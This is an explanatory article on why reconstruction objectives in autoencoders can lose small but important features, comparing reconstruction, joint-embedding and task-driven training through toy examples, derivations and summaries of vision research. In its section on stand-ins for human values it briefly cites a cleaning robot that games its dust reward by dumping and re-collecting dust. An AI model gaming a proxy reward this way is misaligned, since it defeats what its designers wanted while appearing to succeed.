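# Why reconstruction objectives can miss value-relevant features of the world

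## What reconstruction rewards, and what makes a feature value-relevant

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input. Its encoder turns the input, such as a photograph of 50,000 pixel values, into a much shorter list of numbers called the latent, and its decoder builds an approximate copy of the input from the latent. The latent is too short to hold everything, so it acts as a bottleneck, and training determines which information it keeps. Engineers often need the latent more than the copy, because they pass it to another program, such as a classifier, a robot's controller or a monitor that looks for signs of danger.

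Whether that works depends on what information the latent has kept. A reconstruction objective measures how far the copy is from the original, so it depends most on whatever makes up most of the input, which in a photograph may be sky, grass and texture. People may care about a feature that covers only forty pixels. To test whether the latent kept that feature, researchers freeze the latent and train a probe, a small classifier or regression, to predict the feature from it.

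The difficulty is older than deep learning. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) started from lossy compression, where an engineer first picks a distortion function to score the difference between a signal and its compressed copy. They pointed out that this choice already selects the features to preserve, whether or not the engineer knows which ones matter. In their example of speech, a transcript is orders of magnitude smaller than the sound wave and keeps all the words, but loses the speaker's voice. Whether it is a good compression depends on what the recording is for. They proposed naming a second variable, such as the words or the speaker's identity, and defining the relevant information in the signal as what the signal tells us about that variable.

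### Three families of objective

Write x for an input, E for the encoder and D for the decoder. A reconstruction objective minimises

average of ‖x − D(E(x))‖²

where the double bars stand for the sum of squared differences, pixel by pixel. Many variants hide part of the input or add noise before encoding, and still score the copy against the clean original. Nobody has to label anything, which is a large part of the appeal.

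A joint-embedding objective has no decoder. It takes two views of the same input, x′ and x″, which are altered copies such as two crops or two recolourings, and minimises

average of ‖E(x′) − E(x″)‖², with every latent number held at variance 1 and uncorrelated with the others.

Without the condition on variance, an encoder that gave the same output for every input would have a loss of zero. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses essentially this form to represent the whole family. Contrastive learning, the best-known member, prevents collapse to a constant output by pushing the latents of different inputs apart. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) shows that, with many such comparisons, the loss trades off pulling matched views together against spreading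 all the latents evenly over a sphere.

A task-driven objective adds a read-out r, which predicts a chosen target y from the latent, and minimises

average of ‖y − r(E(x))‖².

The target can be a label, a reward or a human judgement. (For categories the error measure is usually a different one, but the structure is the same.)

All of these objectives contain a human decision about what matters. In a task-driven objective, the decision is explicit in the choice of target, y. In joint-embedding training, it is in the choice of views. For example, recolouring the images trains the encoder to ignore colour. In reconstruction, it is in the choice of error measure, and is easy to overlook because squared pixel error looks neutral.

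### Value-relevant features and their stand-ins

A value-relevant feature is a property of the world that human preferences or judgements depend on, such as whether someone is hurt, whether a statement is true, or whether the mug a robot is carrying is upright. People mostly infer such properties from what they see, as Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem*. Two images with nearly identical pixels can differ in these properties if, for example, one shows a smile and the other a grimace.

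Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) make this idea more formal in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*. They model a person as having a representation that picks out what matters for a task from everything they sense. For a robot carrying coffee, the person's representation might include the efficiency of the movement, the angle of the mug and the distance from the owner's belongings. The robot's latent is good to the extent that it captures all of these features and little else.

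Researchers cannot directly observe a person's representation, so experiments need stand-ins. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes the same problem for reward designers. Objectives such as maximising happiness or minimising a passenger's discomfort are typically not measurable, so designers use proxies such as trip time in seconds, cost in dollars, peak acceleration in place of collisions, or a satisfaction score in place of comfort. Sometimes no measurable proxy exists, the proxy cannot be observed during training, or an agent can game it. In a stock example that Bobu and colleagues repeat, a cleaning robot rewarded for collecting dust does best by dumping its dust and sweeping it up again.

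Experiments on learned features mostly rely on class labels, rewards, task success and human ratings, which differ in how close they are to what people care about. A class label records which object is in a picture. This is slightly relevant, because human preferences are largely about objects, but it usually matters little whether a dog is a terrier. The reward in a video game is a number that a programmer chose. Task success comes closer if somebody actually wants the task done. Human ratings come directly from people, but a rating of which two pictures look most alike is still some way from a rating of what matters. Psychologists call this concern construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. These stand-ins seem adequate for the narrow question of whether an objective loses small features that somebody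 needs, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a latent represents anything like happiness or honesty.

The word "value" can also cause confusion. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and Sutton and Barto's textbook defines the value of a state as roughly the total reward the agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards. "Expected return" is a clearer name for this quantity, since the reward may be a poor measure of what anyone wanted. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) separates the true reward function, which expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes and which the agent does not know, from the proxy that the agent optimises instead. A latent can support excellent predictions of expected return while carrying very little information about human values. If a driving agent earns points only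 for speed, an injured pedestrian affects its expected return only to the extent that the collision slows the car.

### A background and a warning light

A small example shows how the objectives differ. A camera watches a machine, and each observation consists of two numbers. The background brightness b changes with the weather and has variance 100. The warning light h is +1 when on and −1 when off, half the time each, so it has variance 1. The two are independent, both average zero, and the latent holds a single number. Let the encoder and decoder be linear. (This matters: with unlimited precision, a nonlinear encoder could interleave the digits of two numbers and store both in one.)

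Minimizing reconstruction error keeps the background, b, and drops the light, h. If the latent holds b, the decoder rebuilds the background exactly but has no information about the light. Its best prediction for h is the average, 0, which is off by 1 every time, so the squared error is 1. If the latent holds h, the decoder rebuilds the light but misses the background, and the squared error is 100. Blending the two does not help either, since a latent equal to b + h leaves an error of about 1.98.

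The light made up 1/101 of the total variance, about 1%, so an engineer who checks the average error will think the autoencoder is excellent, even though every reconstruction shows the light halfway between on and off. For the same reason, a linear autoencoder trained on more variables keeps the directions of greatest variance, the principal components. Balestriero and LeCun (2024) report in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* that a deep autoencoder also learns these directions first.

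This calculation depends on the light's scale, not its importance. Suppose the engineer multiplies errors on the light by a weight w. Dropping the light now adds w to the loss, while dropping the background still adds 100, so the objective favors keeping the light once w exceeds 100. This fix works, but whoever sets w must already know that the light is there and that it matters, which makes the objective effectively task-driven.

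An explicitly task-driven loss, with h (the light) as the target, is simpler. The error is 0 if the latent encodes h and 1 if it encodes b (the background), so training keeps the light and discards the background. It would discard the light if the target were brightness.

In joint-embedding training, the choice of views determines which feature the latent keeps. The variance condition rescales the latent, so b can enter only as b/10 and its raw size no longer matters. Suppose the views redraw b, so that two views of one observation share the same light h but have unrelated backgrounds b. A latent that holds h matches exactly across the views, for a loss of 0. A latent that holds b/10 gives two independent numbers of variance 1, whose squared difference averages 2, so training keeps the light. If the views redraw h instead, the losses swap and training discards the light. An engineer could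 cause this unintentionally, for instance by randomising small bright spots to teach the encoder to ignore glare.

| Objective | Loss if the latent holds b | Loss if the latent holds h | What training keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 1 | 100 | background |
| Task loss on h | 1 | 0 | light |
| Joint-embedding, views redraw b | 2 | 0 | light |
| Joint-embedding, views redraw h | 0 | 2 | background |

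Most real views fall between these extremes. For linear models, Van Assel and colleagues prove that joint-embedding training ranks directions by the fraction of their variance that the views preserve. If the views add independent noise of variance 1 to both numbers, they preserve 100/101 of the background's variance but only half of the light's, so the background still ranks higher. Joint-embedding training therefore favors larger features when the views disturb large and small features by the same amount.

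The joint-embedding loss needs much less noise than reconstruction does, though. If the noise falls on b alone, any amount is enough for this loss to rank the light first. By the paper's corresponding formula, an autoencoder that receives the noisy b and has to rebuild the clean one would keep the background until the noise reached a variance of 9,900.

If the latent holds two numbers instead of one, reconstruction stores both b and h and the error falls to 0. Leaving out the light would still add 1 to the error, and now there is room for it. With a thousand independent background variables of variance 100, a latent of 1,000 numbers drops the light and a latent of 1,001 keeps it. Reconstruction keeps features in order of variance, so a low-variance feature is kept if there is space left. How often there is space left in practice is an empirical question, but it may well be often for a large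 model with a long latent.

### Present, readable, used

Even a latent with room for the light may store it awkwardly, because a reconstruction loss requires only that the decoder can undo whatever the encoder did. With nonlinear networks, for example, the two latent numbers could be b and a second number s, which equals h when the background is brighter than average and −h when it is darker. The light is still fully present in the latent, since the decoder can use the sign of b to recover h from s and produce a perfect copy.

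A linear probe, which predicts h from a weighted sum of the latent numbers, nevertheless fails. The second number matches the light only half the time, so the best-fitting regression gives both latent numbers a weight of zero. A slightly richer probe that can multiply s by the sign of b predicts h correctly in every case.

Readability depends on the reader as well as on the latent. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) measure information relative to what an observer can compute. By this measure, computation can create usable information, even though processing a signal can never add information about anything under Shannon's standard definition. Latents that are hard to read also create a practical problem, because fitting a complicated map from a robot's latent to a person's concepts could take a great many human labels. This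 is why Bobu and colleagues allow only a linear map in their measure of alignment.

A probe with enough capacity can memorise its training examples, and its accuracy then reflects the probe more than the latent, as Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*. One way to check for this is to train the same probe on randomly shuffled labels and measure its accuracy. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because the feature may be absent or may be present in a form the probe cannot decode.

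A probe cannot show whether the system acts on a feature, because researchers fit the probe afterwards and the original model plays no part in its predictions. For example, a controller could receive b and h in the cleanest possible form, use b to adjust the camera's exposure, and ignore h. A probe could then read the warning light perfectly, but the machine would still overheat because the controller doesn't use h.

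Testing whether a model uses a piece of information requires an intervention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two. Amnesic probing deletes the direction that the probe reads from the model's internal activity, then checks whether behaviour changes. Activation patching copies the relevant part of that activity from a case where the light is on into a case where it is off. If the controller then shuts the machine down, it was using the light. If a deletion doesn't change behaviour, the model may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

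If information about the light is absent from the latent, no system with access only to the latent can recover it. Even if the information is present and readable, the system may not act on it. Readability can be enough, however, when people build their own alarm on top of the latent. Barez and colleagues make this exception for safety monitors, since a probe that reliably detects danger is useful whether or not the model itself uses the same information.

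## Image recognition: why the pixels that vary most say least about the object

Lighting, sky and walls account for most of the variation in a photograph's pixels, while the details that distinguish a spaniel from a terrier account for very little. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, by Balestriero and LeCun, gave the first full account of how this affects image recognition. It was already known that autoencoders make convincing copies of photographs, but that classifiers do worse with their latents than with joint-embedding latents. The paper's explanation combines algebra for linear networks with experiments on deep ones. Later work has supported parts of it and found some clear exceptions.

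### Why a linear autoencoder finds principal components

We can treat an image as a list x of D pixel values, with the average image subtracted. A linear decoder builds its copy as a weighted sum of K fixed patterns, using the K latent numbers as weights, so all its copies lie in a K-dimensional subspace S of the space of images. The copy closest to x is the perpendicular projection of x onto S. A linear encoder can compute the latent numbers that produce this projection, so training reduces to choosing S.

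Principal component analysis supplies useful axes for this choice. It finds D perpendicular directions along which the images vary without correlation, and orders them by variance, so that σ₁² ≥ σ₂² ≥ … ≥ σ_D². Let a_k be the fraction of the k-th direction that S captures (formally, the squared length of that direction's projection onto S). The average error is then

σ₁²(1 − a₁) + σ₂²(1 − a₂) + … + σ_D²(1 − a_D)

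Each fraction lies between 0 and 1, and they add up to K because S has K dimensions. The error is smallest when a = 1 for the K directions with the largest variances and a = 0 for the rest. The latent then holds the top K principal components, regardless of what the images show.

Balestriero and LeCun prove that the linear analysis also applies to deep networks when the decoder is linear and the encoder is sufficiently powerful, and at the start of training with any decoder.

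### Measuring the conflict with labels

To compare reconstruction with classification, they analysed a single encoder that serves both, with the loss

‖WᵀVᵀX − Y‖² + λ‖ZᵀVᵀX − X‖²

Each column of X is an image, and the matching column of Y is its label, for instance a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. V is the encoder, W is a linear classifier and Z is the decoder. The first term is the classification error, the second is the reconstruction error, and λ sets the balance between them. At λ = 0 the solution is an ordinary least-squares classifier, and as λ grows without limit it approaches principal component analysis.

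For any given encoder, ordinary regression gives the best W and Z, so they drop out of the problem. The remaining problem depends on two tables that compare every image with every other. XᵀX records how similar two images are pixel by pixel, and YᵀY records whether they share a label. If the encoder can assign any latent to any image, the best K latent numbers are the top K eigenvectors of YᵀY + λXᵀX, which are the K patterns that best account for the combined table. Reconstruction and classification share a solution for every λ only if the top K eigenvectors of the two tables span the same subspace, which the authors report never happens in practice.

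A yes-or-no condition that always fails is not very informative, so they also defined a continuous measure. Write u₁, u₂, … for the eigenvectors of the pixel table XᵀX, largest first. Then

alignment(K) = (‖YᵀYu₁‖² + … + ‖YᵀYu_K‖²) / (the same sum over all the eigenvectors)

When the classes are of equal size, this quantity measures how well a linear classifier can fit the training labels from the K numbers that a linear autoencoder keeps, as a fraction of how well it could fit them from every direction in the data. It rises from 0 to 1 as K increases.

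Alignment varied a lot across seven datasets. For images without backgrounds, it was already high when the latent was a fifth as long as the image. It was lower for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) than for CIFAR-10 (10 classes), though both contain similar small photographs. For TinyImageNet, which has more varied photographs in 200 classes, alignment rose in proportion to the length of the latent and reached 1 only when the latent was as long as the image.

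If the top tenth of the directions by variance holds about a tenth of the label information, then a high-variance direction is on average about as useful to a linear classifier as a low-variance one. But the reconstruction loss gives far more weight to the high-variance direction.

### Classifying filtered photographs

Balestriero and LeCun computed the principal components of TinyImageNet, projected every training and test image onto a subset of them, and trained a small convolutional network (a ResNet9) from scratch on the filtered images. The network classified 45% of test images correctly when trained on the top components, which hold 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% when trained on the bottom components, which hold only 20%. The top components preserve the broad layout of light and dark, which is often not enough to identify the object.

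The bottom components performed better than the top ones at every level of filtering, with or without augmentation of the training images, except on datasets without backgrounds.

The two percentages add up to more than 100, so the filtered sets overlap in the middle. The bottom set leaves out the directions that hold 80% of the variance, but it contains many more directions, because variance in natural images falls steeply after the first few components. The experiment therefore shows that a set's share of pixel variance is a poor guide to its share of useful information. It does not show that the most variable directions are individually the least informative, and the straight line for TinyImageNet suggests that they are not.

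### Slow to learn and easy to miss

A latent with enough dimensions can also encode the lowest-variance principal components, but training may take a long time to reach them. "Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception" reports that when a deep autoencoder's reconstructions are projected onto the principal components at successive stages of training, the error disappears from the highest-variance components first. The order is the same for convolutional and fully connected networks. In the simplest linear models, gradient descent removes error along each direction at a rate proportional to its variance, so a direction with a hundredth of the variance takes about a hundred times as long. The paper suggests this as one reason masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, keep improving at classification even after 1,600 passes through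 ImageNet, long after their reconstructions look good.

Reconstruction error is a poor indicator of whether these features are missing. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The two autoencoders in each pair had the same ResNet34 architecture and settings, but one was also trained to classify the images, using a label loss and a linear classifier attached to its latent. Both reached the same reconstruction error on training and test images, but for a given error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The gap appeared with both linear and nonlinear probes, so it was not only because the information was encoded nonlinearly.

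The experiment shows that average reconstruction error is not enough to tell whether a latent contains the useful features. It does not show that two ordinary autoencoders with equal errors will differ by forty points by chance, because the better autoencoder in each pair had trained on the labels. Encouragingly, adding the useful features barely reduced reconstruction quality. The authors attribute this to the width of the latent, and note that the required width grows with image resolution and background complexity.

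Ghandikota's undergraduate thesis, *The ’Ill-Posed’ Reconstruction Gap of Masked Autoencoders*, which Balestriero supervised, extended the comparison to 586 masked autoencoders. Accuracy differed by 55 to 65 percentage points among models with nearly equal reconstruction error. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the label loss had weights from −1 to +1, and a negative weight deliberately pushes the latent away from the labels. Models with positive weights scored about 73–75%, while those with negative weights scored 9–11%, roughly chance for ten classes. Models with a weight of zero also scored at chance, although ordinary masked autoencoders do far better. This may be because the probe learned through the same weighted label loss, in which case a weight of zero would have left it untrained.

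### Hiding patches and adding noise

A label loss needs labels. A cheaper remedy is to corrupt the input before encoding it, but the type of corruption matters.

Suppose an engineer adds independent Gaussian noise of variance n to every pixel. In the linear case, training then ranks a direction with variance s by the score

s² / (s + n)

which increases with s whatever the value of n. The order of the directions stays the same, so the latent keeps the same top K. In the warning-light example, noise of variance 10 on both numbers gives the background a score of about 91 and the light a score of about 0.09. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for linear models, this kind of noise makes no difference to the resulting classifier, whatever the labels are.

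Masking, which blanks out parts of the image, can change the order because it damages some patterns more than others. The visible patches still reveal most of a broad pattern that is partly hidden, but they give the model no information about a pattern that lies entirely within a hidden patch. The authors calculated alignment for masks of one, two and four pixels a side, with 0% to 99% of the image hidden. Masking improved alignment on CIFAR-100, mainly for short latents. On a set of Arabic digits, where alignment was already high, every mask larger than a single pixel reduced it.

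An engineer without labels can use the same algebra to check whether a corruption changes the solution, but not whether the change will help. *From Pixels to Components* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the usual practice of hiding random patches. The paper says it is "rather unrealistic" to assume that whatever two sets of patches share will predict the labels, and proposes hiding principal components instead.

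The masked autoencoder (MAE), which Kaiming He and colleagues published in 2022, applies this idea to deep networks. It cuts an image into square patches, hides about 75% of them, and passes only the visible ones to the encoder. The decoder then predicts the hidden pixels. In the notation used earlier for reconstruction, the loss, which *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (2026) sets out, is

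average of ‖x_hidden − D(E(x_visible))‖²

with the hidden pixels rescaled to a standard size. The high masking rate is deliberate. Neighbouring patches look alike, so a model could fill small gaps from local colour and texture. As *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) explains, heavy masking encourages the model to learn the global structure of the image instead. Balestriero and LeCun put the benefit of masking at roughly 24 points of ImageNet accuracy, from about 50% to 74%.

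### Handwriting, where the ink is the signal

If the argument is right, reconstruction should do well wherever the information people need also accounts for most of the pixel variance. *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace* (Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza, 2026) tested this on handwriting. A scanned line of text is mostly ink on a plain background, and images differ largely in the position of the strokes.

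They repeated the projection experiment on six collections in five languages, from medieval German to modern English, and got the opposite result. A network that received only the top components read the text almost as well as one that received the full image. A network that received only the bottom components could barely read anything, even though it was given enough of them to match the variance of the top set.

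They then trained the same encoder with six methods and froze it. MAE and SimMIM predict hidden pixels. I-JEPA and V-JEPA-2 are joint-embedding predictive architectures, which predict the latents of hidden regions. MoCo-v3 contrasts altered copies of images, and SigLIP matches images with their transcriptions. The table gives the average percentage of characters each system got wrong. The linear probe reads one position at a time, while the sequence probe can combine information along the line. For the last column, the researchers attached a language model and trained the whole system on labelled text.

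| Method | Learns to predict or match | Sequence probe | Linear probe | Whole system trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | hidden pixels | 5.5 | 11.2 | 4.5 |
| SimMIM | hidden pixels | 8.7 | 19.0 | 8.1 |
| V-JEPA-2 | hidden latents | 10.6 | 37.2 | 9.5 |
| I-JEPA | hidden latents | 14.7 | 53.7 | 12.5 |
| SigLIP | image and transcription | 14.5 | 44.0 | 15.0 |
| MoCo-v3 | altered copies | 19.2 | 78.3 | 8.4 |
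| No pretraining | – | – | – | 5.7 |

Reconstruction clearly performs best with frozen encoders. Its advantage is greatest with the linear probe, so its latents contain more information about the characters and make that information easier to extract. MAE also needed fewer labels. With a tenth of them, its error rate was 8.8%, lower than that of any latent-prediction or contrastive method using all of them. When the researchers replaced synthetic handwriting with real handwriting in pretraining, the two pixel-predicting methods improved and the other four got worse.

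After full training, shown in the last column, MoCo-v3 nearly caught up with SimMIM, and a system with no pretraining beat every method except MAE. The comparison may also have slightly disadvantaged contrastive learning, because Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza used its general-purpose form and left out variants that compare individual characters or short stretches of a line. They tested only Latin scripts and one encoder size, with one random seed per experiment. Still, the projection result reversed on all six collections, which strongly supports the underlying mechanism and rules out any general claim that reconstruction discards what matters.

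### Masked prediction at scale

For photographs, which do have backgrounds, the best counterargument comes from larger and better-designed masked autoencoders (MAEs). Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that design flaws held back the original MAE (*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*). Their model, Pixio, still learns only by predicting hidden pixels, but they trained it on 2 billion web images and changed three parts of the method.

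One flaw was that the decoder was too small. In an MAE encoder with 32 layers, the most useful features for classification came from around layer 24. Labelling each image by its nearest neighbours in the latent space gave 62.1% accuracy on ImageNet at that layer and 55.0% at the last. The researchers suspected that the final layers were helping to reconstruct pixels, which is the decoder's job. In their own training runs, deepening the decoder from 8 layers to 32 raised accuracy at the end of the encoder from 35.3% to 55.8%. Making the decoder both deep and wide spoiled the results, possibly because it then did some of the encoder's job.

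They also hid larger blocks, because a model can fill in a single missing patch by copying its neighbours. Hiding patches in groups of two by two improved accuracy by 19 points, but groups of eight by eight gave poor results because their contents were unpredictable. Lastly, they gave the encoder several vectors to summarise the whole image, instead of MAE's one. Going from one to four raised accuracy from 63.3% to 75.1%.

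A failed experiment by Yang and colleagues supports Balestriero and LeCun. When they scored the model on the visible patches as well as the hidden ones, its performance fell substantially across tasks. Copying the visible patches seems to be harmful, and most of the benefit of pixel prediction comes from inferring the hidden ones.

The latent is also much larger than the one in the linear theory. Pixio's largest encoder produces 3,072 numbers for each patch of 768 pixel values. Features no longer have to share limited space in the latent, and the mask is what makes the task difficult.

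The natural comparison is with DINOv3, Meta's leading joint-embedding model, which learns by matching latents across different views of an image. The next table compares frozen encoders on depth estimation and on segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel. It also compares systems that recover the camera's position from two photographs. The Pixio encoder here has 631 million parameters and the DINOv3 encoder has 841 million. Each learned to reproduce the latents of a much larger model.

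| Task | MAE | DINOv3 | Pixio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor depth, error in metres (lower is better) | 0.465 | 0.320 | 0.268 |
| Segmentation, overlap score on ADE20K | 37.6 | 52.3 | 53.6 |
| Camera position, accuracy score on ScanNet++ | 65.6 | 68.5 | 80.5 |

Pixio also averaged 78.4 against DINOv3's 75.3 on a set of robot-control tasks. With a simpler read-out, however, the two were level on ADE20K segmentation, and DINOv3 was slightly better at judging relative depth in driving scenes.

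Image size may account for some of the segmentation result. Yang and colleagues used images 256 pixels wide for these tests. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a segmentation score of 54.8 for the same DINOv3 model at 512 pixels, above Pixio's 53.6. The read-outs may also differ, so the comparison is rough. The depth result seems more reliable, since the error in DINOv3's own evaluation was 0.352.

A linear probe still classifies ImageNet photographs less accurately from Pixio's latents than from DINOv3's, although the gap narrows considerably when the last encoder layer is also trained on the labels. Part of the gap probably comes from the data. ImageNet pictures made up about a tenth of DINOv3's training because its developers repeated them many times, while Pixio's developers did not deliberately include any. In a smaller experiment with Pixio's method, nearest-neighbour accuracy was 77.2% after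 training on ImageNet and 59.5% after training on web images, but the web images gave better depth estimates. Since the objective was the same in both cases, the choice of pictures can matter as much as the choice of loss.

Yang and colleagues present pixels as a less biased target than labels or hand-designed views, since people decide only which images to capture. But they also sampled hard-to-reconstruct images more often, and filtered out pictures with little colour variety to reduce the amount of text. Mask size was another choice, and they found that smaller masks suited depth estimation while larger ones suited segmentation. These choices are mild interventions compared with labelling, but each favours some features over others, as the choice of views does in joint-embedding training.

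It is also unclear how much the ImageNet gap matters, since class labels are only a rough stand-in for what people value. A household robot may need to know the distance to the edge of a table more than the breed of the dog beneath it, and the pixel-trained model does better on distance. None of these benchmarks tests whether a latent encodes that a person in the picture is hurt, so they don't show which objective would be more likely to preserve that information.

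Newer evidence from 3D vision again favours latent targets. *MaskedVGGT* (2026) describes a system that learns 3D structure from several photographs of a scene with large parts hidden. It compares different prediction targets for the hidden parts: raw pixels, features from a frozen DINOv3, features from a slowly updated copy of the model itself, and the clusters those features fall into. Predicting features worked better than predicting pixels, and predicting clusters worked best. Pixio's clearest wins were in geometry, but given this result, they do not establish that pixels are the best target even there. However, the comparison covers only one system and does not test Pixio's deeper decoder or very large training set.

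## Joint-embedding training: ignoring noise depends on choosing the right views

In the warning-light example, joint-embedding training ignored the background when each view had a newly drawn one. Van Assel and colleagues calculated, for both joint-embedding and reconstruction, how closely the views must imitate the irrelevant variation in a dataset before an encoder will discard it. When that variation is large, the imitation can be much less close for joint-embedding than for reconstruction. When it is small, joint-embedding needs the closer imitation.

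### How closely the views must imitate the noise

The model divides the data into perpendicular directions. A few carry signal, meaning features that later tasks need, and the rest carry only noise. Noise here means anything irrelevant to those tasks, including a photograph's background as well as its grain. The latent has exactly as many numbers as there are signal directions, so each noise direction it stores takes the place of a signal direction.

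Suppose the data have variance s in a signal direction and g in a noise direction. When a view is made, ordinary augmentation, such as cropping or recolouring, adds variance t to the signal direction and u to the noise direction. The engineer can also add an imitation of the noise, drawn afresh for each view and multiplied by α, which adds variance α²g to the noise direction and nothing to the signal direction. At α = 1, the imitation adds as much variance as the noise already in the data.

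The fresh draws of noise matter because the original noise is the same in both views of an image, so an encoder can lower a joint-embedding loss by matching that noise across the views. An autoencoder also has to reconstruct the original noise, since it is part of the image.

As before, linear models rank the directions by a score and fill the latent from the top. If a direction has variance v in the data and the views add variance a, the scores are

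reconstruction: v² / (v + a)

joint-embedding: v / (v + a)

The extra factor of v in the reconstruction score gives large directions a head start.

An encoder discards the noise if every signal direction outscores every noise direction. Let R be the lowest reconstruction score of any signal direction, and J the lowest joint-embedding score. A noise direction has v = g and a = u + α²g, so reconstruction needs

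R > g² / (g + u + α²g), which rearranges to α² > g/R − u/g − 1

and joint-embedding needs

J > g / (g + u + α²g), which rearranges to α² > 1/J − u/g − 1

Each condition must hold for every noise direction. The thresholds differ only in their first term, which grows with the noise in reconstruction but stays fixed in joint-embedding.

Suppose the signal has variance 1, and ordinary augmentation adds 0.25 to the signal's variance and nothing to the noise. Then R and J both equal 1/1.25, or 0.8.

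| Noise variance | Reconstruction needs α above | Joint-embedding needs α above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.1 (α² > 125 − 1) | 0.5 (α² > 1.25 − 1) |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | no requirement (α² > 0.625 − 1) | 0.5 |

When the noise has a variance of 100, joint-embedding needs views that add a further 25 to that variance, while reconstruction needs views that add 12,400. It would be hard to add that much without also damaging the signal. The two methods need the same amount of added variance when the noise is as strong as the signal.

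Below that point, an autoencoder drops the noise because it is small. But a joint-embedding encoder keeps even very faint grain at α = 0. The grain is identical in both views, so it scores a perfect 1, while the signal scores 0.8 because cropping has disturbed it.

Ordinary augmentation can also accidentally make joint-embedding ignore noise, through the term u/g. If cropping and recolouring add a variance of more than 25 to the noise direction in the first row, joint-embedding needs no deliberate imitation of the noise. For reconstruction, an extra 25 lowers the threshold only from 11.14 to 11.12. This accidental effect is probably part of why standard views work so well on photographs, where much of the irrelevant variation is in colour, lighting and framing.

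Training on more images does not lower either threshold. The scores depend on the variances of features such as background brightness, and more images make the estimates of those variances more precise without changing the variances themselves.

Supervised training is different because it scores features by their relation to the label. In a small sample, some noise will match the labels by chance, and a linear classifier will put weight on it. These chance correlations shrink as the sample grows, roughly with the square root of its size, and the weight on the noise goes to zero. Van Assel and colleagues prove this for any α, but they assume that the noise is independent of the label, which is often false. For example, if people mostly photograph dogs on grass, more photographs will not teach a classifier to ignore the grass.

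### Tests on damaged photographs

To see whether deep networks behave the same way, the researchers trained a masked autoencoder (MAE) and two joint-embedding methods, DINO and BYOL, on damaged versions of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In DINO and BYOL, a network learns to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. Each image was damaged in the same way every time it appeared in training. The table gives linear-probe accuracy at the mildest and most severe of five damage levels.

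| Method | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 64.9 → 46.8 | 61.6 → 44.8 | 64.1 → 51.3 | 25.1% |
| DINO | 68.7 → 60.2 | 67.6 → 59.0 | 69.4 → 64.9 | 10.5% |
| BYOL | 66.7 → 58.7 | 67.2 → 56.4 | 70.1 → 63.8 | 12.4% |

MAE lost about 16 percentage points on average, DINO about 7 and BYOL about 8. The comparison between MAE and DINO is cleaner because both used the same vision transformer (ViT-B/16), while BYOL used a convolutional network (ResNet-50). Each method also kept its own default views, so the test compares whole training recipes, not only loss functions.

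The result agrees with the theory but tests it only loosely, because only the Gaussian noise resembles the noise the theory assumes, which adds variation and leaves the signal intact. Pixelation and blur destroy detail, and MAE did just as badly with pixelation as with Gaussian noise.

A second experiment tests the role of α more directly. The researchers damaged CIFAR-10 images, then added the same kind of damage to the views. With heavy fog, this raised the accuracy of SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, from 49.0% to 67.1%. In the heaviest fog, it raised the accuracy of VICReg, whose loss is close to the joint-embedding formula given earlier, from 43.5% to 70.9%. Across 80 combinations of damage type and severity, matched views helped SimCLR in 67.5% of cases. They did not help with spatter, perhaps because the added droplets hid parts of the object. The researchers knew exactly what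 damage to imitate because they had added it to the data themselves.

### Easy features that crowd out hard ones

Besides keeping noise that the views leave unchanged, an encoder can lose a useful feature because another feature, which may also be useful, is easier to match across the views. Researchers call this feature suppression, and most of the evidence for it comes from contrastive learning.

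The usual contrastive loss turns training into a recognition test. Let z be the latent of one view, z⁺ the latent of the other view of the same image, and z₁, z₂, … the latents of other images, all scaled to length 1. The loss for this image is

−log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / (exp(z·z⁺/τ) + exp(z·z₁/τ) + exp(z·z₂/τ) + …) ]

The loss is small when z is much closer to its partner than to any other latent. A lower temperature τ concentrates training on the other latents closest to z. Any feature that identifies the image and survives the augmentation will lower the loss, and once a few features make it small, there is little pressure to learn others.

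*Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) measures the effect with purpose-built datasets. For one of them, Chen, Luo and Li placed two handwritten digits on a canvas, kept the first 20 pixels wide and enlarged the second. They trained linear probes to classify digits of each size. On SimCLR's latents, the probes were 98.7% accurate when both digits were small. Accuracy on the small digit fell to 87.5% when the second digit was 50 pixels wide, 24.9% at 60 pixels and 20.3% at 80, not far above the 16.5% for an untrained network. Accuracy on the large digit stayed at about 99%, and a supervised network gave almost perfect accuracy on both. Lowering the temperature raised the worst SimCLR result, but only to 39.9%.

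Critics make the same complaint about reconstruction, that a large object displaces a small one. The loss here does not add up pixel errors, but the large digit was apparently enough to tell the images apart.

In another dataset, Chen and colleagues attached a random number to each image as extra colour channels, which the augmentation did not change. In the previous model, this is a noise direction with u = 0 and α = 0. A few bits of this number were enough to stop SimCLR from learning anything useful about the picture. Each added bit halves how many other images in the batch share an image's number, so with ten bits and a batch of 1,024, only about one other image does. Larger batches make the recognition test harder, but the batch has to double to offset each extra bit.

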